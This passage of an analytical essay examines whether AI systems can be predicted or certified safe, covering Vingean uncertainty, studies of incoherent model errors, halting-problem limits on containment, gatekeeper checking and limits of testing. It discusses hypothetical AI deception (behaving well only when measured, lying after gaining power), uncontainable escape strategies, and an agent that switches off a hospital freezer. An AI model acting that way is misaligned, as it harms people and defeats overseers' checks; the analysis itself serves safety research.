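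They found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules, and could not tell whether they failed on the other 16 for a deep reason or for lack of computing power. Having a coarse version doesn't make a rule predictable, since the coarse version can be as complicated as the original. No one has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. They had such a proof for only one rule in the set, rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can. They found a predictable coarse version of that rule too, but it is trivial. It tracks a pattern, 01010, that the rule never produces, so it predicts only that the pattern will be absent after the start. *Prediction* (2010) describes rule 110 as becoming relatively simple at the coarser scale, which makes the finding sound more useful than it is.

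Irreducibility in the details does not imply unpredictability at every scale. The air molecules in an office follow chaotic paths, but a heating engineer can still predict how warm the room will be. A predictable coarse quantity helps only if it is the one people care about. We can safely predict that a language model agent will keep producing text, but that doesn't help us predict whether it will cause harm.

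Even when a developer can't otherwise predict what an AI system will do, they can run a copy of it first. Given the same input and the same random numbers, the copy does the same thing as the original, so one extra run gives an exact answer. This doesn't work when the inputs don't exist yet, as when an agent is about to negotiate with a stranger whose replies depend on what the agent writes.

### Opponents better than the predictor

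Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came across another kind of unpredictability when he tried to write a story involving a mind greater than any human's. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write that story. An author can't work out what such a character would do without being as clever as the character.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided in order to build a program that played better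 than they did.

As a game-playing program gets stronger, a spectator becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator who can't tell which it will choose gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second machine in the same position picks every move at random, giving each legal move an equal chance. The spectator's forecasts of the next move are identical for the two machines, but he expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. He should also assume that a strange move by Deep Blue probably has a purpose he missed, whereas a strange move by the random machine is probably a blunder.

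The spectator is confident that Deep Blue will win because he knows Deep Blue's goal and how well it plays. His move probabilities can't be the source of that confidence, because he couldn't trace where the moves lead. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive. One reader commented on the essay that there is nothing mysterious about this, since a thermostat works the same way. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on who is in the room, but the temperature stays near 20 degrees.

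### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's paper on unpredictability turns Vinge's principle into a short proof by contradiction. It runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

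The proof shows less than it might appear to. If $P(d)$ means that a certain person can predict decision $d$, what it refutes is the claim that $P(d)$ holds for every $d$, and

$$\neg\,\forall d\; P(d) \iff \exists d\; \neg P(d).$$

So there is at least one decision the person can't predict. She might still predict 999 out of 1,000, possibly including all the dangerous ones. Yampolskiy's qualifier, "precisely and consistently", allows for this.

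The steps from prediction to intelligence also assume that the person works alone. A clerk who doesn't know the rules of chess could predict Deep Blue's moves accurately by entering each position into a second copy of Deep Blue and reading off its move. He could then make the same decisions as Deep Blue, but this wouldn't make him a great chess player. The clerk and his computer together may be as smart as Deep Blue, but then there is no contradiction, because the definition compares a superintelligence with people, not with people who have computers. Arbital's version avoids this problem by specifying that the prediction happens "without machine aid". A reader of that page points out that a person could even do Deep Blue's calculations by hand, though it would take impossibly long.

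This gap matters a great deal for AI safety because the people who most need to predict a system's behaviour usually own the system and can copy, run and inspect it. A prediction tool also need not be as capable as the system if it only has to forecast one feature of that behaviour, such as whether the system will try to send data outside the company.

Finally, the proof concerns decisions, not their results. Yampolskiy accepts this, noting that the developers of Deep Blue and of the Go and chess program AlphaZero could predict that their programs would try to win, but not what they would do on each turn. He grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and compares it with predicting the outcome of a physical process without following its atoms. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. That seems reasonable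 for moves but wrong for results, since a larger gap makes the winner easier to predict.

Vinge described writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with greater intelligences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen thought Vinge had gone too far. Hanson invited both to debate the idea in 1998 (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Bostrom thought one could predict with fair confidence that a superintelligence would colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if there were several competing agents, economics should predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that people would influence the values of whatever they built, and that a technologically advanced civilisation would reshape the world to fit its values. One could therefore list the plausible values and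 expect the future to settle into the state that one of them favours most.

Nielsen's objection was more modest. He agreed that predictions would become much less reliable, but thought people could still rule out some possibilities, for example by using the laws of physics. I find this more useful for limiting harm than Bostrom's forecasts, because ruling out an outcome already sets a limit on what can happen. In the same way, Konopinski and his colleagues ruled out the bomb igniting the atmosphere without knowing how powerful it would be.

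### Strategies that nobody would recognise

Ruling out an outcome is only as reliable as the knowledge it rests on, and a superintelligence might know things that people don't. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot think of all the strategies open to it. In the weaker form, people don't think of a strategy but could see why it works if somebody showed it to them. For example, a chess commentator who misses a winning sacrifice can usually explain it afterwards.

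The strong form involves facts that the observers lack. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river. If he saw a drawing of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect it to work, because he would not know the physics it relies on. An agent is strongly uncontainable if its plans rely on facts that we don't know, so that we could not predict what a plan would do by reviewing it in advance.

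How far this worry extends depends on the domain. Even a superintelligence can do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows the basic strategy. But the game runs on a physical computer, so we can be confident about the game without being confident about the machine that plays it. In a hypothetical example on Arbital, a program uses the computer's transistors as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

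The main argument that people face strong uncontainability is historical. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have the laws of nature completely right. Human psychology is a particular concern because it is complicated and past tricks for exploiting it have often surprised people. But some domains do seem well understood. Chemists know enough to be confident that no chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, whoever designs it. I think this supports bounds that rest on well-tested physics and few assumptions about people, and counts against using a person's review and approval of the agent's plan as the safeguard.

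Surprising strategies don't require superior intelligence, though. A system that is worse than people overall may search options they would never consider, and according to Arbital, most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour are of this sort. The hospital's agent in the freezer example didn't need exceptional intelligence to find a socket nobody had thought about.

### When the predicted outcome is the wrong one

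A spectator can predict that Deep Blue will win because he knows it is trying to. If he is wrong about its goal, its skill makes his forecast worse. Suppose the friend driving to the airport believes the flight leaves from the city's other airport. A good driver will reliably take the passenger to the wrong airport, whereas a bad driver might get lost and reach the right one by accident.

The main dispute over whether Vingean uncertainty is reassuring concerns the system's goal. Optimists point out that people can predict the results of a highly capable system without following its steps. Pessimists reply that this works only if people know the goal, and that if the goal is wrongly specified, the same reasoning implies that the system will succeed at something nobody wanted. Wiener's bottle factory was predictable in this sense. The robot that its trainers thought had learned to solve labyrinths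 would also have been predictable if they had known that it favored red floors. Even Bostrom's forecast, which he offered against Vinge's pessimism, depends on knowing which values end up in control, and it is reassuring only if those values are good.

Even when the goal is correct, knowing it lets people predict only the features of the outcome that it mentions. A spectator who is certain that Deep Blue will win still can't predict which pawns will be left on the board. Similarly, anybody could have predicted the lower electricity bill without knowing what would happen to the vaccines in the freezer. Vingean reasoning is therefore least helpful with side effects. To predict those, people have to know what the system would avoid while pursuing its goal, or limit what it can reach.

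### Do AI systems have consistent goals at all?

All of this assumes that a system that goes wrong is pursuing a goal, but it might instead fail haphazardly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the statistical distinction between bias and variance to try to measure which kind of failure is more common.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 0. One model answers 3 every time. Its average squared error is 9, and all of it is bias, because the model is consistently wrong in the same way. Another answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Its average squared error is also 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. In general,

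$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

An error-incoherence of 0 means a model always makes the same mistakes, as one would expect if it were competently pursuing a wrong goal. A value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues generally asked for at least 30 attempts at each task and adapted this formula to the kind of answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software that automatic tests could check, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which are several generations behind the current models.

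The clearest result is that, on every task, variance made up a larger share of a model's error the more the model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this by itself, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but the longer ones were more incoherent. This doesn't fully show that long reasoning *causes* inconsistency, because a question with several tempting wrong answers, each requiring a long justification, would produce the same pattern.

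The results by model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post, they give the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

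LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this conclusion depends on an odd use of the word "incoherent". Under that usage, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million counts as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. A broken model counts as perfectly coherent if it gives the same answer to everything. He also thought that most of the experiments showed larger models becoming more coherent or staying the same, and that the paper ignored the possibility of a deceptive system.

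Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for the blog post, which he said was hasty, and revised it to make clear that the measure concerns the make-up of errors and not their number. He defended the paper, arguing that companies train models to make fewer errors but not to make errors of one kind or the other, so it is worth asking what the remaining errors look like. On size, he replied that two of the three main comparisons showed more capable systems making less coherent errors. This is weaker support than it sounds, because one of the two was the experiment with small purpose-built models, the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and famous humans by intelligence and coherence, and the comparison that used language models had mixed results.

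Sohl-Dickstein answered the concern about deception by saying that a scheming system would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, which would appear as bias. That is true only if the system schemes during the measurement. If it behaved well on exam questions and software repairs, and badly only when it had something to gain, its scheming would not add to the bias measured on those tasks.

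Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, have since measured newer models in a different way. They wrote 175 short, clear questions, most of them either high-stakes or with an obviously desirable answer, so that a consistent model would have little reason to vary. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model sort the replies into groups that contradict each other. If a fraction $p_k$ of the replies falls into group $k$, the spread is the entropy

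$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

and $e^H$ is roughly the number of different positions that the model holds. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 1.06 positions per question. Models that the researchers had given a narrow extra round of training, for example on insecure computer code, did much worse. Asked 20 times who it was, one of these gave five incompatible identities.

Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size. These measures can disagree with the paper's. If a model gives the right answer 95 times out of 100, its most common answer is correct, so a method that judges bias by the most common answer attributes all of the model's error to variance and rates it as maximally incoherent, even though it nearly always gives the same answer.

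I would therefore put little weight on the claim that larger models are messier. The finding about length has held up better. Graham and colleagues did not test it, since they asked single questions and gave the models no tools or long tasks. An agent has the most opportunity to do damage during long tasks.

"Incoherence" may also cover failures with different remedies, as *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues. The hospital's agent might have read the storeroom inventory and lost track of it a thousand steps later. It might never have looked for an inventory, or it might have had the inventory in view and switched the freezer off anyway. Repeating the inventory just before the decision should prevent the first failure, and letting the agent ask for more information should prevent the second. Only the third suggests that something is wrong with the agent's values.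 The post predicts that the first failure is the most common in long tasks, but its author had not yet tested this.

For Premise 1, the difference between bias and variance matters more than which of them causes more errors. Suppose one run in a thousand goes wrong at random, independently of the others. Nobody can predict which runs will fail, but out of a million, about 1,000 will, and the number will rarely be off by more than 100, which is predictable enough for an insurer to work with. If a vote of three independent runs decides whether the hospital's agent may cut a circuit, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is about three in a million. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but warned that this is often impractical once a system acts in the world, where actions can't be undone and retried. Voting before the action avoids that problem,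 provided the errors are independent. Voting doesn't correct bias, because if the agent consistently treats freezers as a waste of electricity, all three runs will vote to switch this one off.

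## What the theory of computation rules out

Mathematicians have known since the middle of the twentieth century that no program can read the code of every program it might be given and correctly report whether that program would ever do harm. If one could, developers could use it to check their AI systems, and it would hardly matter that people can't follow the systems' reasoning. Some authors infer that nobody can make a powerful AI system safe, but that depends on whether a limit on checking every program also applies to the particular system being built.

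### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that starts at 1 and keeps doubling until it passes 1,000 stops after ten doublings. If it starts at 0, it never stops, because twice 0 is 0. Other programs are much harder to judge. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can correctly determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

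Suppose somebody has written one, called Checker. We can then write a short program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program as input and does two things.

1. It runs Checker to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
2. If Checker's answer is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Checker outputs "halts" and halts if Checker outputs "runs forever". Checker is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

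A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. The halting problem, the question of whether a program eventually stops, is undecidable. Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but if it never halts, running it for longer can't confirm that.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that almost every question about what programs do is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. The only exceptions are questions with the same answer for every program. For example, no algorithm can determine for every login program whether it accepts exactly one password. Whether a program causes harm is also a question about what it does, so Rice's theorem applies. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 instructions, which anyone can answer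 by counting.

### A program that is safe only if another never stops

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to AI. It defines a hypothetical function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on input D, the state of the world, would harm people, and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and otherwise lets it run. To show that Harm can't be computed, the paper uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program T and an input I and has two lines.

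1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a program that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first line hurts nobody, because T runs in isolation from the outside world. The computer reaches the second line only if the first one finishes. Therefore

$$\text{HaltHarm}(T, I) \text{ harms people} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

Anyone who had the function Harm could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T halts on I, for any T and I. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this, so neither Harm nor Control exists.

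The proof is correct, but its definition of containment requires Control to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A program that blocked everything would never let a harmful program through, yet it would not meet this definition. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people must accept some positive error rate, however small, in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They don't distinguish between allowing a harmful program and blocking a harmless one. A checker that blocks every program it can't verify as harmless can avoid ever allowing a harmful one, though it will also block some harmless ones.

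### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

Writing for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns a procedure that must work for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose which programs to write. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are pessimists about AI safety, agree. They note that people make reliable calculators, although no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program behaves like one.

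To show how hard it can be to tell whether a program will ever stop, Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 tiny programs, each with five internal states, that seemed to run forever although nobody had proved it. By 2024, an online collaboration had settled every one of them.

Even a single, specific program can be hard to prove safe. Consider a program that searches through all proofs from the usual axioms of arithmetic and does harm if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Mathematicians are confident that it will never find one. But Kurt Gödel showed that, if those axioms are consistent, they can't be used to prove their own consistency, so proving this program safe takes stronger axioms. Engineers rarely encounter such a program unless they write one deliberately.

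*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) draws the much stronger conclusion from Turing and Gödel that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. This is true if it means that some questions about the model's behaviour have no general method of solution, but the question people care about may not be one of them.

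Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection about particular programs. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of every program. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that a system solving useful problems would have little reason to run them. The first claim is less convincing now that agents routinely write and run their own code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that language models with external memory can already simulate any program, and argue that engineers must show how a highly intelligent system could lack this ability.

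A better answer concerns the other half of the assumption, that the system's language includes the instruction HarmHumans. A web page can run any computation inside a browser, but if the browser gives it no instruction for reading the user's files, no program on the page can read them unless a bug in the browser lets it. This holds for every program, including those whose behaviour nobody can predict. Even if a system can compute anything, what it can do still depends on its permissions.

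### What a gatekeeper can confirm

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out in more detail what a checker can and can't achieve. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper must back each verdict with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. There are three rules.

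- A program must never perform a forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe.
- It must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it has read.
- It must eventually answer every request.

Violations of the first rule are easy to certify. If the certificate is "opens the safe at step 4,210", anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. But no system of certificates can cover every program that follows the rule. Such a system would cover every HaltHarm-style program whose first line never finishes, and so would certify that the program run on that line never halts. We could then solve the halting problem by running any program while searching for a certificate that it never halts, because eventually either the program would halt or we would find the certificate.

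The second and third rules are harder to check than the first, because no system of certificates can cover all their violations either. Two reports that agree so far may differ in the next line. If one is shorter, the program that wrote it may have finished or may just be slow. A customer who has waited a year for an answer might get it tomorrow, and no matter how many customers have had answers, the next might wait forever.

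Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a rule about visible behaviour only when a finite record settles it permanently. Rule-writers can use this result to choose rules that can be confirmed. No certificate for "never makes an unapproved payment" works for every compliant program. The weaker rule "logs an approval before its first payment" does have such a certificate, because nothing later can undo the approval once the log shows it.

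His best example is a short, legible program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is such a sum, is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program would pass every test that anyone could run, but no one can certify it without proving a conjecture that has been open since 1742. In September 2026, as 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This doesn't show that the program is safe, because the two numbers need not be prime.

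Such a program may eventually be certified. For example, a similar program could open the safe only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Nobody could certify that program until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, as described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). So a gatekeeper's "don't know" can reflect the current state of mathematics rather than a permanent limit.

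### A time limit makes checking possible but slow

If no program may run for more than an hour, the question becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper can run a program for an hour with the safe disconnected and see whether it would have opened the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that reads the code instead can always be both faster and right.

The argument is Turing's with a clock added. Suppose a checker is always right about whether a program opens the safe within $T$ steps. Write a program that runs this checker on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". If the checker takes $t$ steps, the program has the verdict after roughly $ct$ steps, where $c$ allows for the overhead of running one program inside another. If $ct$ is less than $T$, the program still has time to make the verdict wrong. An always-correct checker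 must therefore take

$$t \gtrsim \frac{T}{c}$$

steps on this program. When a checker uses the whole time limit, the program runs out of time before it has the verdict.

Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for the full limit and was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that tossed a coin.

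How much this matters depends on the time limit. Waiting an hour to check an hour-long program may be acceptable, but the limit set by a real computer's finite memory is too long to be practical. A computer with $m$ bits of memory can be in $2^m$ states, so a program that has run for more than $2^m$ steps must be repeating itself, and in principle one can stop watching. With only 300 bits, that is about $10^{90}$ steps.

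### The checkable list

A gatekeeper does not need a correct verdict on every program. Let $P$ be the set of programs that obey the rule and $O$ the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit because somebody needs them. It is enough to find a set $A$ with a workable membership test such that

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

The list $A$ contains only safe programs and includes every program that people need, although it omits some safe ones. The hospital in the freezer example might admit only programs made up entirely of commands to the lighting circuits. It could check this by reading the commands, and the check would work whether or not the programs halt.

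Several working systems already do something like this. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs, called eBPF programs, to its core only if an automatic verifier can prove them safe. The verifier also rejects some safe programs. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum instead limits running time by charging for each step of a computation and stopping when the payment runs out.

The list leaves out some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on very small machines, with three to five internal states. The crudest list, which admits only machines with no forbidden instruction, included 71.9 per cent of the harmless machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For the rule about secrets, the share included in a list of machines that publish nothing fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. A better list would include more, but no list with a sound test can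 be complete. For any such test, someone could write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound test can't certify this program, because the program would then open the safe. The program therefore never finds a certificate and never opens the safe, so it is harmless but missing from the list.

This is the paper's most important result for Premise 2, the claim that people can bound harm in advance only if they can predict what the system will cause. The hospital only has to recognise the programs it is prepared to run, and doesn't have to predict which program the agent will write.

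### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

The programs in these proofs are contrived. To find out how often ordinary programs cause the same difficulty, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent ever performed the forbidden operation, and most of those did so within the first six steps.

In this sample, longer programs needed longer tests, but the tests did not have to be very long. A test that stopped after 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2 per cent of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

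For the rule about secrets, by contrast, the test wrongly rejected some compliant programs no matter how long it ran, between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of them depending on program length. Pérez-Acle traced the errors that persisted in long tests to programs that publish the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two memos, so one copy is ahead of the other whenever the test stops.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about code that nobody has designed to deceive the gatekeeper, but less so about a misaligned agent, whose programs would not be a random sample and which might have a reason to delay the forbidden step. He also says that the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave.

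### Building from parts that halt

If we can't reliably check arbitrary systems, we could build systems that are easy to check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a few components and operations that have been proven safe, and combining them only in ways that keep the proof valid. It also proposes requiring every system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps, so that questions about the system's behaviour become decidable.

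The halting requirement is easy to meet even for the largest neural networks. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations for each output. A language model uses such a network to produce one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and operators cap the number of tokens. In their preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues point out that running the model in a loop to make an agent removes the guarantee that it will halt, but a counter that stops the loop restores it.

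Proving that the system is harmless is much harder. If a network's input is $L$ bits long, checking all $2^L$ inputs would settle the question, but Melo and colleagues describe this as "decidable, though untractable". A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Cleverer methods may need far fewer checks, but Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking the safety of a sufficiently flexible network is coNP-complete. No known method for such problems avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Like the other theorems, this result concerns the hardest cases, and it doesn't support Yao's wider claim that no AI system can ever be suitable for safety-critical work.

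Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding method, filtering the outputs. A judge, meaning a program that recognises acceptable outputs, replaces any it rejects with a fixed harmless output. This works for any network that halts, however large, provided that someone can write the judge, which they admit is the main difficulty. Their example is a network that estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat, with a final step that forces the answer to lie between 0 and 1. That step guarantees an answer in the right range but doesn't make the network any better at recognising cats.

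A program that runs two components one after the other always halts if each component does, but components that are harmless separately can cause harm together. For example, a component that ranks a hospital's circuits by power consumption is harmless, and one that switches off whichever circuit it receives is usually harmless. If the first sends its results to the second, they can spoil vaccines by cutting power to the refrigerators.

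### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem. He accepts that one can check any single finite machine by exhaustive search, although in the worst cases this takes an impossible amount of work. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can certify a property across all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita argues that certifying only the machine a developer is about to run may not be enough, because a system that can rewrite itself may later become a different machine.

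He represents the rewriting by a rule $\Phi$, which turns the program $x$ into its next version $\Phi(x)$. He then considers the set of programs whose safety status the update leaves unchanged:

$$\{x : x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}\}.$$

He proves that no algorithm can decide which programs belong to this set if the update makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions. He concludes from this that no algorithm can take a system known to be safe now and determine whether it will be safe after its next change. Only a system that has stopped changing what it does could be permanently certified as safe.

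The theorem holds, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In his example, a program has the required property if it gives an answer for every input, and the update deletes its answers to all inputs except 0, so every program that had the property loses it. Anyone who knows that the present version has the property can therefore predict, without any computation, that the updated version won't. The set is undecidable only because it also includes programs whose present status nobody knows. For some other updates, prediction is impossible in general, for instance if the next version's safety depends on whether an arbitrary computation finishes.

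Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem need not apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes. The system could also stop after each change and wait for a new check. Both measures apply the idea of the checkable list to updates. They let the system keep improving, but it must forgo some improvements that would have been safe, and nobody knows how many.

### Can a system predict its own decision?

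Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make an argument about deliberation, which they call the self-prediction argument. It is meant to rule out a safety check even for one particular intelligent system, something the halting problem does not do. It depends on the check being simpler than the system, so that the system could run the check on itself and learn its own decision in advance.

This resembles the program that runs the checker on itself. In Pérez-Acle's version, a checker that uses the whole time limit is right about that program because the program can't get the verdict in time to act on it. So a check may succeed by being slower than the system instead of simpler. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a check that is more complex than the AI without being intelligent, but they call it "purely stipulative" and worry that an intelligent one would need a check of its own.

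The step from decisions to outcomes is also a problem, because some outcomes can be known before the decision is made. A chess player can't know her move before she has thought about it, but she knows for certain that it will be legal, and knowing this doesn't end her deliberation. Likewise, an agent with no means of opening the safe can know in advance that the safe will stay shut, whatever it decides. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define safety in terms of outcomes, so a check of this kind ought to count as a safety check. Their argument is stronger when the agent has the means to open the safe and only its decision could keep it shut, but even then the argument rules out only certainty.

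### Proofs about code and harm in the world

These theorems rule out a universal checker that would correctly sort every possible program into safe and unsafe, but they don't rule out a safe system. They give Premise 1 some solid support, since a system that can run any program raises questions that no general method can answer. They lend very little support to Premise 2, because a gatekeeper that is allowed to refuse harmless programs can still guarantee that the forbidden operation never happens.

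But a forbidden operation is not the same as harm. Pérez-Acle describes his forbidden operation as a specified event, "not a model of harm". The command that switches off a storeroom socket is identical whether the socket powers a freezer or a lamp, so reading the agent's code would not reveal which it is. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving their function the entire state of the world as an input, which no real checker will have.

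Someone therefore has to translate "do no harm" into a statement about commands and circuits, and a proof does not protect against a bad translation. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture. He wrote a faulty version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In Lean's whole-number arithmetic, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, which let the primes 3 and 3 satisfy his statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checking programs correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true. But 3 and 3 add up only to 6, so they were not a valid pair for 999,997 of the 999,998 numbers he examined.

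The hospital could prove that its agent never switches off circuit 14, but somebody has to check in the storeroom that the freezer is on that circuit.

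## What testing can and cannot show

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no amount of testing can show how an AI system will behave in use. Developers can run a system on thousands of tasks, count the failures, and release it if there are few enough. Engineers trust most machines in a similar way, without proof that they are safe, because they have watched them work. If testing could show how an AI system would behave in use, it would hardly matter that no procedure can check every program.

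### Arvan's argument

In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan (2025) summarises a proof he published in the journal *AI & Society*. The argument has four steps.

1. A large language model is too complicated for anyone to read off what it has learned. Researchers have to infer this from observation, either of the model's answers or of activity inside its network.
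2. They can observe the model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet.
3. For any finite set of observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit just as well as the aligned one. (A function here is a rule that gives a response to every situation.)
4. So observation can't show that the model has learned the aligned function, and people will find out that it hasn't only when it misbehaves.

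Arvan compares the function "tell humans the truth" with "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity at exactly midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie". Both give the same answers until that moment, so no earlier test could tell them apart. The date has now passed without any model taking power. That rules out the second function, but a version with a date in 2027 still fits all the behavior observed so far.

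Arvan argues that giving the model good goals doesn't help, because a goal such as "what's best for humanity" also has endless interpretations. In the film *I, Robot*, for example, a machine tries to enslave people to protect them from each other. Arvan adds that no test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, because researchers can only simulate that.

In his second step, he calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large." This is an exaggeration, since any limit on a prompt's length makes the number finite. But his argument depends only on testers being unable to try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and that is still true.

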